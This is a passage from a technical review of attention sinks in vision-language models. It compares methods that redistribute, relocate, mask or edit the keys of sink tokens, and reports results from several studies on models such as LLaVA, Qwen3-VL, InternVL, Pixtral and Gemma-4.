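| Attention moved to image tokens in all heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

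Without head selection, the model could no longer answer. The formula suggests that this happened because image weights grew too much in some heads. If a head has 0.98 of its attention on BOS and 0.001 on ordinary image tokens, moving 60 percent of the BOS attention to those tokens multiplies their weights by almost 600, so a head that added almost nothing now adds a large vector. In a selected head with ρ at 0.8, ordinary patches already have at least 0.16 of the attention, so their weights can grow by a factor of at most about 4.

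So heads need their sinks, and redistribution works only when most heads keep theirs. None of these comparisons separates the effect of reducing attention to sinks from that of increasing attention to the image. A control that took the same amount of attention from ordinary text tokens and gave it to image tokens would help separate the two.

Proportional sharing also assumes that the existing weights are largest on the right patches. *SAGE* (2026) reports that the early and final layers of a vision–language model attend to nearly the same image regions whatever the prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. If the detector misses some of those fixed regions, redistribution gives them even more attention.

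### Sinks that come from the vision encoder

Vision transformers also have attention sinks. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), discussed below, linked them to a few patches with very long vectors. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) traced these sinks from the vision encoder into the language model. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, most patches have vector lengths below 60 when they leave the encoder, but three to five per image exceed 100. On average, each encoder sink received 1.13 percent of the attention from the language model's output tokens, compared with 1.27 percent for each sink that forms inside the language model and 0.15 percent for each ordinary image token.

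Inside the language model, the encoder sinks have large values in coordinates 982, 2494 and 3263, which Kang and colleagues' detector does not check. Redistribution in this model therefore presumably treats encoder sinks as ordinary patches and gives them extra attention. Luo and colleagues warn that the reported gains may combine the effects of two kinds of sink.

To see what the encoder sinks contain, they then stopped all tokens from attending to the image tokens, so that no information could pass between patches, and translated each patch's final vector into words. For 300 pictures of cats, the sinks were strongly associated with "cat", while other patches produced far fewer related words. A background patch can evidently carry a summary of the main object.

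Luo and colleagues also tested whether the summary is useful. They collected 600 questions about images and had GPT-4o rate how complex each image was and how much each question depended on the whole scene. They then gave the language model either the encoder sinks alone or all the other image tokens. The model did well with only the sinks on questions about the whole of a simple image, and leaving the sinks out improved its answers to questions about local detail. This is a strong result for three to five tokens out of 576, though it depends on GPT-4o's ratings.

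Their methods therefore keep encoder sinks and adjust how the model uses them. The simplest moves the sinks to the front of the image tokens, so that every later patch can attend to them. It needs no training and raised scores on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images, by 0.2 to 1.8 points in six models. A second method trains separate projectors for sinks and other patches, then selects the sinks, the other patches or both for each question. The selection is based either on the model's own step-by-step assessment of the image and question or on the output of a small trained network. MathVista scores rose by 0.3 to 3.0 points in four models, but the separate projectors may account for part of the gain.

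### Information in a sink and information a head uses

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of sink together in *When Sinks Help or Hurt*. Across 300 images, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 2.6 encoder sinks per image and about seven language-model sinks per layer. The team trained linear classifiers on the tokens' internal vectors to predict the number, colours and shapes of objects in computer-generated scenes, and the size of the largest object. Both kinds of sink gave better predictions than five random ordinary patches, especially for the number of objects. In deeper layers, the ordinary patches gradually caught up on colour and shape.

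The language-model sinks are the kind that Kang and colleagues had found dispensable, but the two results are compatible. The classifiers read a token's full internal vector, whereas an attention head passes on only the value vector it computes from that internal vector. The value vector can be short even when the internal vector holds a lot of information, so a sink can be informative to a classifier and still contribute little to the head's output.

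To test directly how the model uses encoder sinks, Choi and colleagues multiplied the sinks' keys by one coefficient and the keys of all other image tokens by another, in one layer at a time. They tried eleven pairs of coefficients that added up to 1, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Scaling the keys also scales the attention scores, as in ZeroTuning, so if one patch has nine times the attention weight of another, a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the ratio to three. Most of the pairs therefore flatten the attention among ordinary patches as well as changing the balance between patches and sinks. None reproduces the unedited model, where both coefficients are 1.

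On MMStar, a benchmark with several types of question, the best settings raised accuracy on fine detail by 2.1 to 6.5 points, depending on the layers. Redistributing attention in layers 4 to 7 raised accuracy on logical reasoning by as much as 7.1 points, but doing so from layer 16 onward lowered it slightly. These gains are probably inflated, because each is the best of 44 attempts (eleven settings in each of four layers), chosen by accuracy on the test questions. In the stronger LLaVA-OneVision-7B, the best gains were only about 2 to 3 points.

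The result for coarse perception, which concerns the scene as a whole, is more convincing. Every setting in every layer lowered accuracy, and even the best lost 1.9 to 4.3 points. Flattened attention could explain most of these losses, but not the one at (0, 1), a setting that alters only the encoder sinks and leaves ordinary patches' keys unchanged. This supports Luo and colleagues' view that the model uses encoder sinks for questions about the whole image.

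Because no single setting suited every task, Choi and colleagues trained a small network that sets the coefficients based on the last prompt token's vector, and kept the rest of the model fixed. At layer 10, the network raised average accuracy by 0.7 points on MMStar and by 2.1 on CVBench, which tests counting, depth and spatial relations. A general-purpose adapter with the same number of trained parameters matched the MMStar gain but lowered CVBench accuracy by 5.3 points, so the gains probably depend on treating sinks separately.

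For counting questions, the network set the sinks' coefficient to about 0.05 and the other patches' to about 0.95, and accuracy rose by 2.5 points. The classifiers had predicted the number of objects from the sinks better than they predicted anything else, so the count may be easy to recover from a sink's vector, but this model counts better when it attends mostly to the other patches.

The exact kind of sink mattered less than expected. Separating the language-model sinks, instead of the encoder sinks, from the other patches gave similar average gains (1.1 and 1.8 points). Kang and colleagues' detector also cannot reliably distinguish the two kinds in other models. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, both kinds have very large values in the same coordinate by layer 4, so redistribution in that model would probably take attention from encoder sinks instead of giving them more.

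Researchers disagree on whether to weaken or strengthen visual sinks. *Shallow Focus, Deep Fixes* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues) also aims to reduce hallucination, but it strengthens visual sinks in the early layers.

### Moving the sink to an added token

Redistribution takes some attention away from the sink but leaves it in place. Another approach moves the whole sink to a token outside the image. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) did this by training encoders with extra register tokens, which removed the patch vectors with unusually large norms in three types of model. But this requires retraining the encoder from scratch.

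Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found a way to add a register to a finished model. They traced the long vectors in OpenCLIP, a widely used encoder, to fewer than ten neurons in its feed-forward layers. These neurons are active at every sink position and almost nowhere else. The procedure has two stages:

1. Run the encoder on a set of images and mark the patches whose vectors exceed a set length. Average each neuron's activation at those patches, using only the layers before the long vectors appear, and keep the neurons with the highest averages (ten for OpenCLIP).
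2. For each new image, add one extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. At each selected neuron, copy the highest activation found at any token to the extra token, and set the neuron to zero everywhere else.

The long vector then forms on the extra token, and the attention follows it there. No patch in the image remains a sink.

A head's output is the sink's contribution plus the other tokens' contribution, σ v_s + (1 − σ) m. Redistribution lowers σ and so increases the other tokens' contribution. Relocation instead keeps σ and v_s if the register has the same key and value as the old sink, so an idle head can stay idle. The output then changes only because the freed patch now has ordinary content of its own.

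Jiang and colleagues tested the model without a register by setting the selected neurons to zero at every token. OpenCLIP's accuracy at recognising objects in ImageNet photographs, without task-specific training, fell by about 20 percent. With the register, it stayed at 71.3 percent, the same as in the unedited model. The encoder therefore needs an attention sink, but a register can serve as the sink instead of an image token.

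The register also takes over the sink's content. In DINOv2, another encoder, a linear classifier identified the subject of the picture 84.5 percent of the time from either the register or an original sink, and 73.3 percent of the time from a patch at the centre of the image. Deleting the register's column from a map would therefore remove a summary of the image, just as deleting a sink's column would.

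Whether relocating attention helped depended on the model and the measure. To test whether the maps became cleaner, the team converted the last layer's attention into an outline of the main object and compared it with outlines drawn by people. In OpenCLIP, mean overlap rose from 34.7 to 40.0 percent, but the share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 76.0 to 74.2 percent. In DINOv2, overlap barely changed, from 38.3 to 38.9 percent. The team also tested a separate method that finds objects from the encoder's internal vectors. In DINOv2, its results on one dataset improved from 32.2 to 53.8 percent correct, close to the 56.2 percent of a version trained with registers. In OpenCLIP, it gained only 0.1 points.

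Relocating a sink can also restore the content of the patch it occupied. Redistribution cannot, because the encoder largely loses a patch's content when a sink forms there, and increasing attention to the patch later does not bring it back. Jiang and colleagues showed the extent of this loss by moving sinks onto misleading words written across photographs. The words fooled the encoder in 50.5 percent of cases before the move and 7.5 percent after it, about the same as when the words were painted over.

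The team then added a register to the vision encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, using 100 of about 100,000 neurons. They did not pass the register to the language model, which therefore received the image without the encoder's sinks. Average accuracy over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2 percent, and accuracy on each benchmark changed by at most 0.8 points.

This is some evidence against the claim that the language model needs encoder sinks. Luo and colleagues could reply that these benchmarks mix local and global questions, so opposite effects might cancel. The summary may also reach the language model through ordinary patches, which can attend to the register inside the encoder and copy part of its content. Running Luo and colleagues' 600 sorted questions on this edited model would help decide between these explanations.

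Relocating the sink left fewer stray bright patches in the language model's attention maps, although BOS and any sinks that form inside the language model remain. In one example, for a prompt about the man closest to the camera, the cleaner map made it easier to see that the model was attending to the wrong place, but relocating the sink did not correct the error.

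## A ten-model test of masking, redistribution and key editing

*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, an October 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, tests ten vision–language models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4 families. They edited the sinks' keys so that the sinks stopped attracting attention, and compared this with deleting bright tokens from the finished visual map. They also tried redistribution on two of the models. To check whether the cleaner maps pointed to the right place, they used images with the relevant object marked. Their main benchmark, V*, has 191 questions about small objects in large photographs and supplies a box around each object. The box covers only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of the image tokens.

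### Which tokens count as sinks

For each image token, Zhang and colleagues average the attention it receives from the question over all heads in a layer, then divide by the total for the image. If r_j is this share and the image has n tokens, the limit of a hundred times an even share is

n r_j ≥ 100

and a sink must also lie outside the box. In Qwen3-VL, where a V* photograph takes up about 3,300 tokens, the limit is about 3 percent of the image's attention.

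Zhang and colleagues compare models at the layer where sinks receive the largest share of image attention, excluding the first quarter of layers. At this layer, sinks received 24 to 81 percent of image attention in seven models. They received at most 12 percent in the other three (Qwen3-VL-2B, InternVL3.5-2B and InternVL3-8B), which the researchers call sink-free. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share a vision encoder but have different language models, and sinks received 2 percent of image attention in InternVL3-8B and 24 percent in InternVL3.5-8B. The researchers conclude that visual sinks come from the language model.

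This conclusion may hold only for very strong sinks. Luo and colleagues traced encoder sinks into the language model of LLaVA-1.5-7B, where these tokens received about eight times as much attention as an ordinary image token. That is far too little for them to count as sinks in this test.

### Finding sinks by their keys

A text sink attracts attention through its key, so if image tokens become sinks in the same way, their keys should point in a similar direction. Zhang and colleagues measure this with a centred cosine:

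c_j = (k_j − k̄) · (k_t − k̄) / (‖k_j − k̄‖ ‖k_t − k̄‖)

where k_t is the text sink's key and k̄ is the average key of all image tokens. Subtracting k̄ removes whatever the image keys have in common.

They scored each candidate detector by the chance that it ranks a random sink above a random non-sink image token. The centred cosine scored at least 99 percent in all seven models with sinks. The length of a token's internal vector, which stood in for older detectors based on extreme activations, worked in the Qwen3-based models and Pixtral but fell to 25 percent in one Gemma-4 model. Even at 99 percent, many ordinary tokens can outrank a sink, because an image has thousands of them and only a few sinks. In the three Gemma-4 models, if an image had k sinks, only 7 to 61 percent of the k highest-scoring tokens were sinks.

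The team edited keys at the peak layer on 20 images to test whether the text sink's direction causes the attention. In the three Qwen3-based models with sinks, removing this direction from the sinks' keys reduced their share of image attention from 36–75 percent to zero. Removing a random direction changed that share by at most two percentage points. When the team gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens received 91 to 97 percent of image attention.

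Pixtral needed a different edit. Its image keys mostly point away from the text sink's key, so an image key with no component in that direction still stands out from the rest. Removing the component from Pixtral's single sink only halved the sink's share of attention, from 49 to 25 percent. Setting the component to the median across the image keys reduced the share to zero.

### The key edit

The final method uses the median for every model. If û is the text sink's key divided by its length, and M is the median of k · û over all image keys, the edit is

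k_j ← k_j − (k_j · û − M) û

It applies at every layer to image tokens with a centred cosine above 0.5. If more than 2 percent of the image tokens exceed that threshold, it leaves the layer unchanged. It does not directly change queries or values.

For a query q_i, the edit changes the token's score by

−(k_j · û − M)(q_i · û) / √d

In an invented example, the sink has a component of 6, the median is 0.5, the query has a component of 10 and d = 100. The edit lowers the score by 5.5, which divides the sink's weight relative to every other token by about 245. The rest of the sink's key is unchanged, so a query that matches the patch's content can still attend to it.

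The table shows the results on V* for the four models that have visual sinks and whose layers can all attend to the whole prompt. The attention figures are averages over several layers.

| Model | Question's attention on the text sink | Brightest image token lies in the box | Accuracy | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57 → 67% | 0 → 47% | 73 → 73% | 99% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54 → 68% | 0 → 41% | 73 → 73% | 98% |
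| InternVL3.5-8B | 44 → 65% | 0 → 72% | 71 → 68% | 94% |
| Pixtral-12B | 40 → 51% | 0 → 16% | 50 → 50% | 97% |

Attention returned to the text sink, while attention on the target stayed about the same. The probabilities for the first word of the answer barely changed, with a KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.001 to 0.004 nats. On 50 larger images from each of two HR-Bench sets, accuracy in these models changed by at most one point.

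The answers survive because moving attention from a visual sink to the text sink replaces one short value vector with a similar one. At the peak layer, the visual sinks held 29 to 77 percent of the image's attention but supplied only 3 to 16 percent of the output vector's length. Their value vectors are less than a tenth as long as a typical image token's and point in much the same direction as the text sink's, with a cosine of 0.7 to 0.8.

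"Not seen" is still too broad a description of visual sinks, because V* and HR-Bench test fine details, while Choi and colleagues found that a different set of models needed encoder sinks for questions about whole scenes. The captions provide a limited check. On what is apparently a measure of agreement between captions before and after the edit, the two Qwen3-VL models and InternVL3.5-8B scored 0.82 to 0.85. InternVL3-8B scored only 0.87, although the edit changes almost nothing in that model, so most of the disagreement in the first three models probably has other causes. Pixtral scored 0.73, so the edit could have had a larger effect on its captions.

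### Why the target becomes the brightest token

An invented row, with all the visual sinks grouped together, shows how the target can rank first without gaining much attention. For simplicity, the edit in this example removes all the sinks' weight.

| | Text sink | Visual sinks | Target | Other image tokens | Other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.010 | 0.070 | 0.20 |
| After | 0.68 | 0 | 0.011 | 0.080 | 0.23 |

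The target gains 0.001, but its share of the image's attention rises from 5 to 12.5 percent because the image has lost more than half of its attention. On a heat map scaled to the image, the target would look much brighter. If it is a single token and no other ordinary image token has a higher weight, it is now also the brightest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the largest share of any single image token fell from 25 to 4 percent.

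The example also weakens one argument for calling the attention "borrowed". As with masking, the other tokens share the freed attention in proportion to their weights, so the text sink receives most of it because it already has the largest weight. Later layers could change that, but the attention would return to the text sink in much the same way if visual sinks had arisen differently. The experiments that copied and removed the key direction are much better evidence of a connection.

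Cleaning the attention map does not reveal the target in every head. At the peak layer, heads that put 80 percent of their image attention on sinks typically gave the target only a tenth of an even share. Heads that put less than half on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times an even share.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, the raw map's brightest token fell in the box for 80 percent of images at the best layer, which was near the middle of the model, before the sinks dominated the map. This fits the pattern in *SAGE*, where middle layers respond most to the prompt. For such a model, choosing an earlier layer may improve the map as much as removing the sinks. It would not help with Pixtral, whose sink is the brightest token at every layer.

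### Masking the finished map

The simplest alternative is to set the brightest image tokens to zero in the saved map, without changing the model. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 100 V* images and did not use the boxes to choose which tokens to remove. The table gives the percentage of images whose brightest remaining token lies in the box, averaged over the upper half of the layers. The last column shows how many of the tokens with more than 100 times an even share of attention were part of the target.

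| Model | Raw map | Above 100× removed | Above 10× removed | Key edit | Removed tokens (100×) in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 17 | 10 | 39 | 3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0 | 18 | 28 | 66 | 2 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0 | 9 | 3 | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 22 | 18 | 5 | 17 | 25 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 57 | 47 | 5 | 56 | 86 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62 | 50 | 5 | 61 | 85 |

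InternVL3-8B has no strong sinks, and masking makes its fairly good map worse because most of the tokens removed are on the target. This is the risk noted earlier for upper thresholds. Lowering the limit to 10 times an even share removes even more of the target.

Masking also leaves some sinks behind. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the key test selects about seven tokens per image, four of which exceed the masking limit of 100 times an even share of attention. The other three receive 10 to 100 times an even share, and their keys align just as closely with the text sink's key, so they can still outrank the target after the top four are masked.

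Masking and the key edit differ both in how they choose tokens and in how they remove them. Masking chooses tokens by brightness and deletes them from the finished map, while the edit chooses them by their keys and changes the model. Deleting the tokens with aligned keys from the finished map would test these two differences separately. In the first edited layer, within a single head, this deletion would rank the remaining image tokens in the same order as the key edit. The table is therefore good evidence for choosing sinks by their keys, but it does not show that cleaning a map requires changing the model.

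*Hawkeye* (2026), a study of vision–language models that read illegible text, masks sinks more carefully. Two or three patches without content held 41 percent of the attention in the 4B base model and 32 percent in the 8B model. The study reports that share separately and excludes those patches from its other measures. An early version of its fine-tuned model seemed to spread attention more widely, but only when the measurement included the sinks. The masking rule removes any patch whose average attention is more than 50 times that of the median patch, so it could still remove a patch the model reads often.

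### Redistribution on the same images

Zhang and colleagues also moved the visual sinks' attention to the other image tokens, in proportion to their existing weights, at every layer while the model processed the prompt. One version did this in all heads, and the other did it only in heads with more than half their attention on the image.

In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention on the target rose by as much as 2.6 times without improving accuracy. In InternVL3.5-8B, it doubled or tripled, and accuracy again stayed flat. The models gave the same answer as before on 89 to 97 percent of questions, and the KL divergence was 0.01 to 0.09 nats, compared with at most 0.004 for the key edit.

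This tests only part of the original redistribution method, which also takes attention from BOS and selects heads differently. The original method made LLaVA-1.5-7B unusable when applied to all heads, whereas these models kept working when redistribution took attention only from the visual sinks. That is consistent with BOS being the sink that heads depend on, although the two results come from different models.

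More attention may also fail to help because the image tokens lack the necessary detail. *InCue* (2026), a method that steers attention during inference, reports that concentrating attention on a very small object barely changes the correct answer's lead, mainly when the image has few tokens, such as 576. That seems a less likely explanation for Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives V* images in full. *InCue* also describes cases where the correct answer gets closer to a confident wrong one without overtaking it, so accuracy can stay flat despite some improvement.

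### Image sinks that Gemma-4 uses

Gemma-4's image sinks have similar keys but a very different role. Most of its layers use sliding-window attention, which lets a token attend only to a limited stretch of the prompt before it. In these layers, the text sink is too far back for the question's tokens to attend to it. The peak layer is a sliding-window layer, and the image sinks there hold between 63 and 81 percent of the image's attention.

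Their value vectors are of ordinary length. At the peak layer, the sinks' contribution was 1.00 to 1.20 times as long as the whole output (a ratio above 1 is possible because other contributions partly cancel it). Removing it left an output whose cosine similarity to the original was only 0.02 to 0.67, compared with at least 0.98 in the four models above. Deleting these columns would therefore discard most of what the layer passes on.

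To test whether image tokens replace the missing text sink, the team reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261 so that the whole prompt fitted in the window. The text before the image then received 37 to 49 percent of the question's attention, up from almost nothing, and the image token with the most attention lost at least two thirds of it. But the attention to the earlier text was spread out, and little of it went to the text sink. The smaller image was also coarser, which could have affected the attention. The result supports the idea that image tokens absorb attention when earlier text is out of reach, but it doesn't show that they replace the text sink specifically.

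The key edit does not work on Gemma-4. In the 12B model, the brightest image token's share fell only from 15 to 13 percent, yet the KL divergence reached 0.53 nats on V*. On the two HR-Bench sets it was 0.002 and 0.085, a gap that Zhang and colleagues have not explained. Because the sinks remained in the map, the small changes in accuracy are little evidence of whether Gemma-4 needs them. It is also unclear whether the sinks carry information about the image or a fixed offset. Swapping in their values from another image would help to settle this.

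### Damage to the smallest models

The key edit lowered Qwen3-VL-2B's accuracy from 68 to 61 percent on V* and by 13 to 14 points on HR-Bench. The map also got worse, and its brightest token fell in the box for 23 percent of images, down from 28 percent. InternVL3.5-2B lost three points on V*.

In layer 2 of Qwen3-VL-2B, the edit created a new sink that received nearly 1,000 times an even share of attention. This can happen because the test for sinks subtracts the average image key, while the edit moves keys along û without subtracting it. A token can pass the test with a component below the median, and the edit then raises its score for any query that points along û. Restricting the edit to the upper three quarters of the layers brought accuracy to 65 percent, against 66 percent in a second run of the unedited model. Anyone using the edit should check for new sinks as well as for the disappearance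 of old ones.

### Cropping with raw and cleaned maps

The team then used the maps to choose which part of the image to enlarge for the model. A separate run with edited keys produces a map from two layers near the middle of the model, and the program selects the window with the most attention, which is a third of the image's width and height. The unedited model starts reasoning about the question. When its uncertainty about the next token first exceeds 1 nat, after at least 32 tokens, the program inserts an enlarged crop of that window and the model continues.

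Across the ten models and four benchmarks, the crop improved accuracy in 39 of 40 cases, by 4.3 points on average. Gemma-4 used raw maps from layers that can reach the text sink. In the 28 cases with both kinds of map, the average gain was 4.1 points with the cleaned map and 2.9 with the raw one, and the cleaned map's advantage came from the models with sinks.

| Model | Crop contains the target's centre on V*, raw | Cleaned | Average gain over four benchmarks, raw | Cleaned |
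|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22% | 90% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 8% | 89% | −0.1 | 3.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 80% | 88% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 13% | 38% | 1.0 | 3.8 |

In the two Qwen3-VL models, the cleaned map is clearly better for finding the object, but the effect on answers is smaller. On V*, Qwen3-VL-8B gained 2.1 points from crops that usually missed the target and 3.7 from crops that usually hit it, a difference of three questions. Some of the gain may come from adding a second image and prompting the model to look again, and a test with random crops would show how much. Across all 28 comparisons, the cleaned map was significantly better in seven and never significantly worse.

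The timing of the crop is largely untested. In six of the ten models, the trigger fired on more than 90 percent of questions in every benchmark, and the study has no control that always inserts the crop or inserts it at a random step. The choice of layers was also not fully independent of the test. For Qwen3-VL-8B, 30 of the 150 images used to choose them came from V*, although the team did not use their boxes or answers. For Gemma-4, the team chose the layers whose crops most often hit the target on 60 V* images. In the late layers of the cleaned maps, the brightest token lies on the edge of the image several times more often than expected by chance, and the team does not correct for this.

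### Related evidence from other models

No independent replication seems to exist yet. The closest work is a concurrent study by Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), *Beyond the Sink Token*, which covers four models outside the original ten. They blocked attention to the text sink and copied its key to another token in the chat template. That token's share of attention rose from about 0.1 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 0.06 to 42 percent in LLaVA-OneVision-7B, but only to 3–5 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Copying the value instead had almost no effect. This supports the claim that the key attracts the attention, though the receiving token was text, not part of an image.

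Copying only the key also lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 35 points on one benchmark and 41 on another. When Zhu and colleagues copied the value too, accuracy changed by about one point. The comparison is not exact, because the token received less attention (about 44 percent) when it had both. Even so, the result suggests that the visual sinks in Qwen3-VL do little harm because they combine a key that attracts attention with a value much like the text sink's.

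The same study found that alignment with the text sink is not unique to visual sinks. Ordinary image keys also have a component along the text sink's direction, which can be positive or negative. Doubling a positive component in one image token multiplied its attention by 3 to 10 on average, while doubling a negative one cut it to between 2 and 13 percent of its former level. Pushing a key by the same amount towards the average query attracted even more attention, so other directions can also increase attention.

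Zhu and colleagues also shrank this component in every key, including those of ordinary tokens, while the model generated its answer. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose by 5.1 points in LLaVA-OneVision-7B and by 0.5 to 2.7 points in the other three models. Answers without a clear final choice counted as wrong, so better formatting may account for part of the gain. This edit changes the ratios among ordinary tokens' attention weights even within a single row, which an edit to the sink alone does not, so the resulting map cannot serve as a cleaned version of the original.
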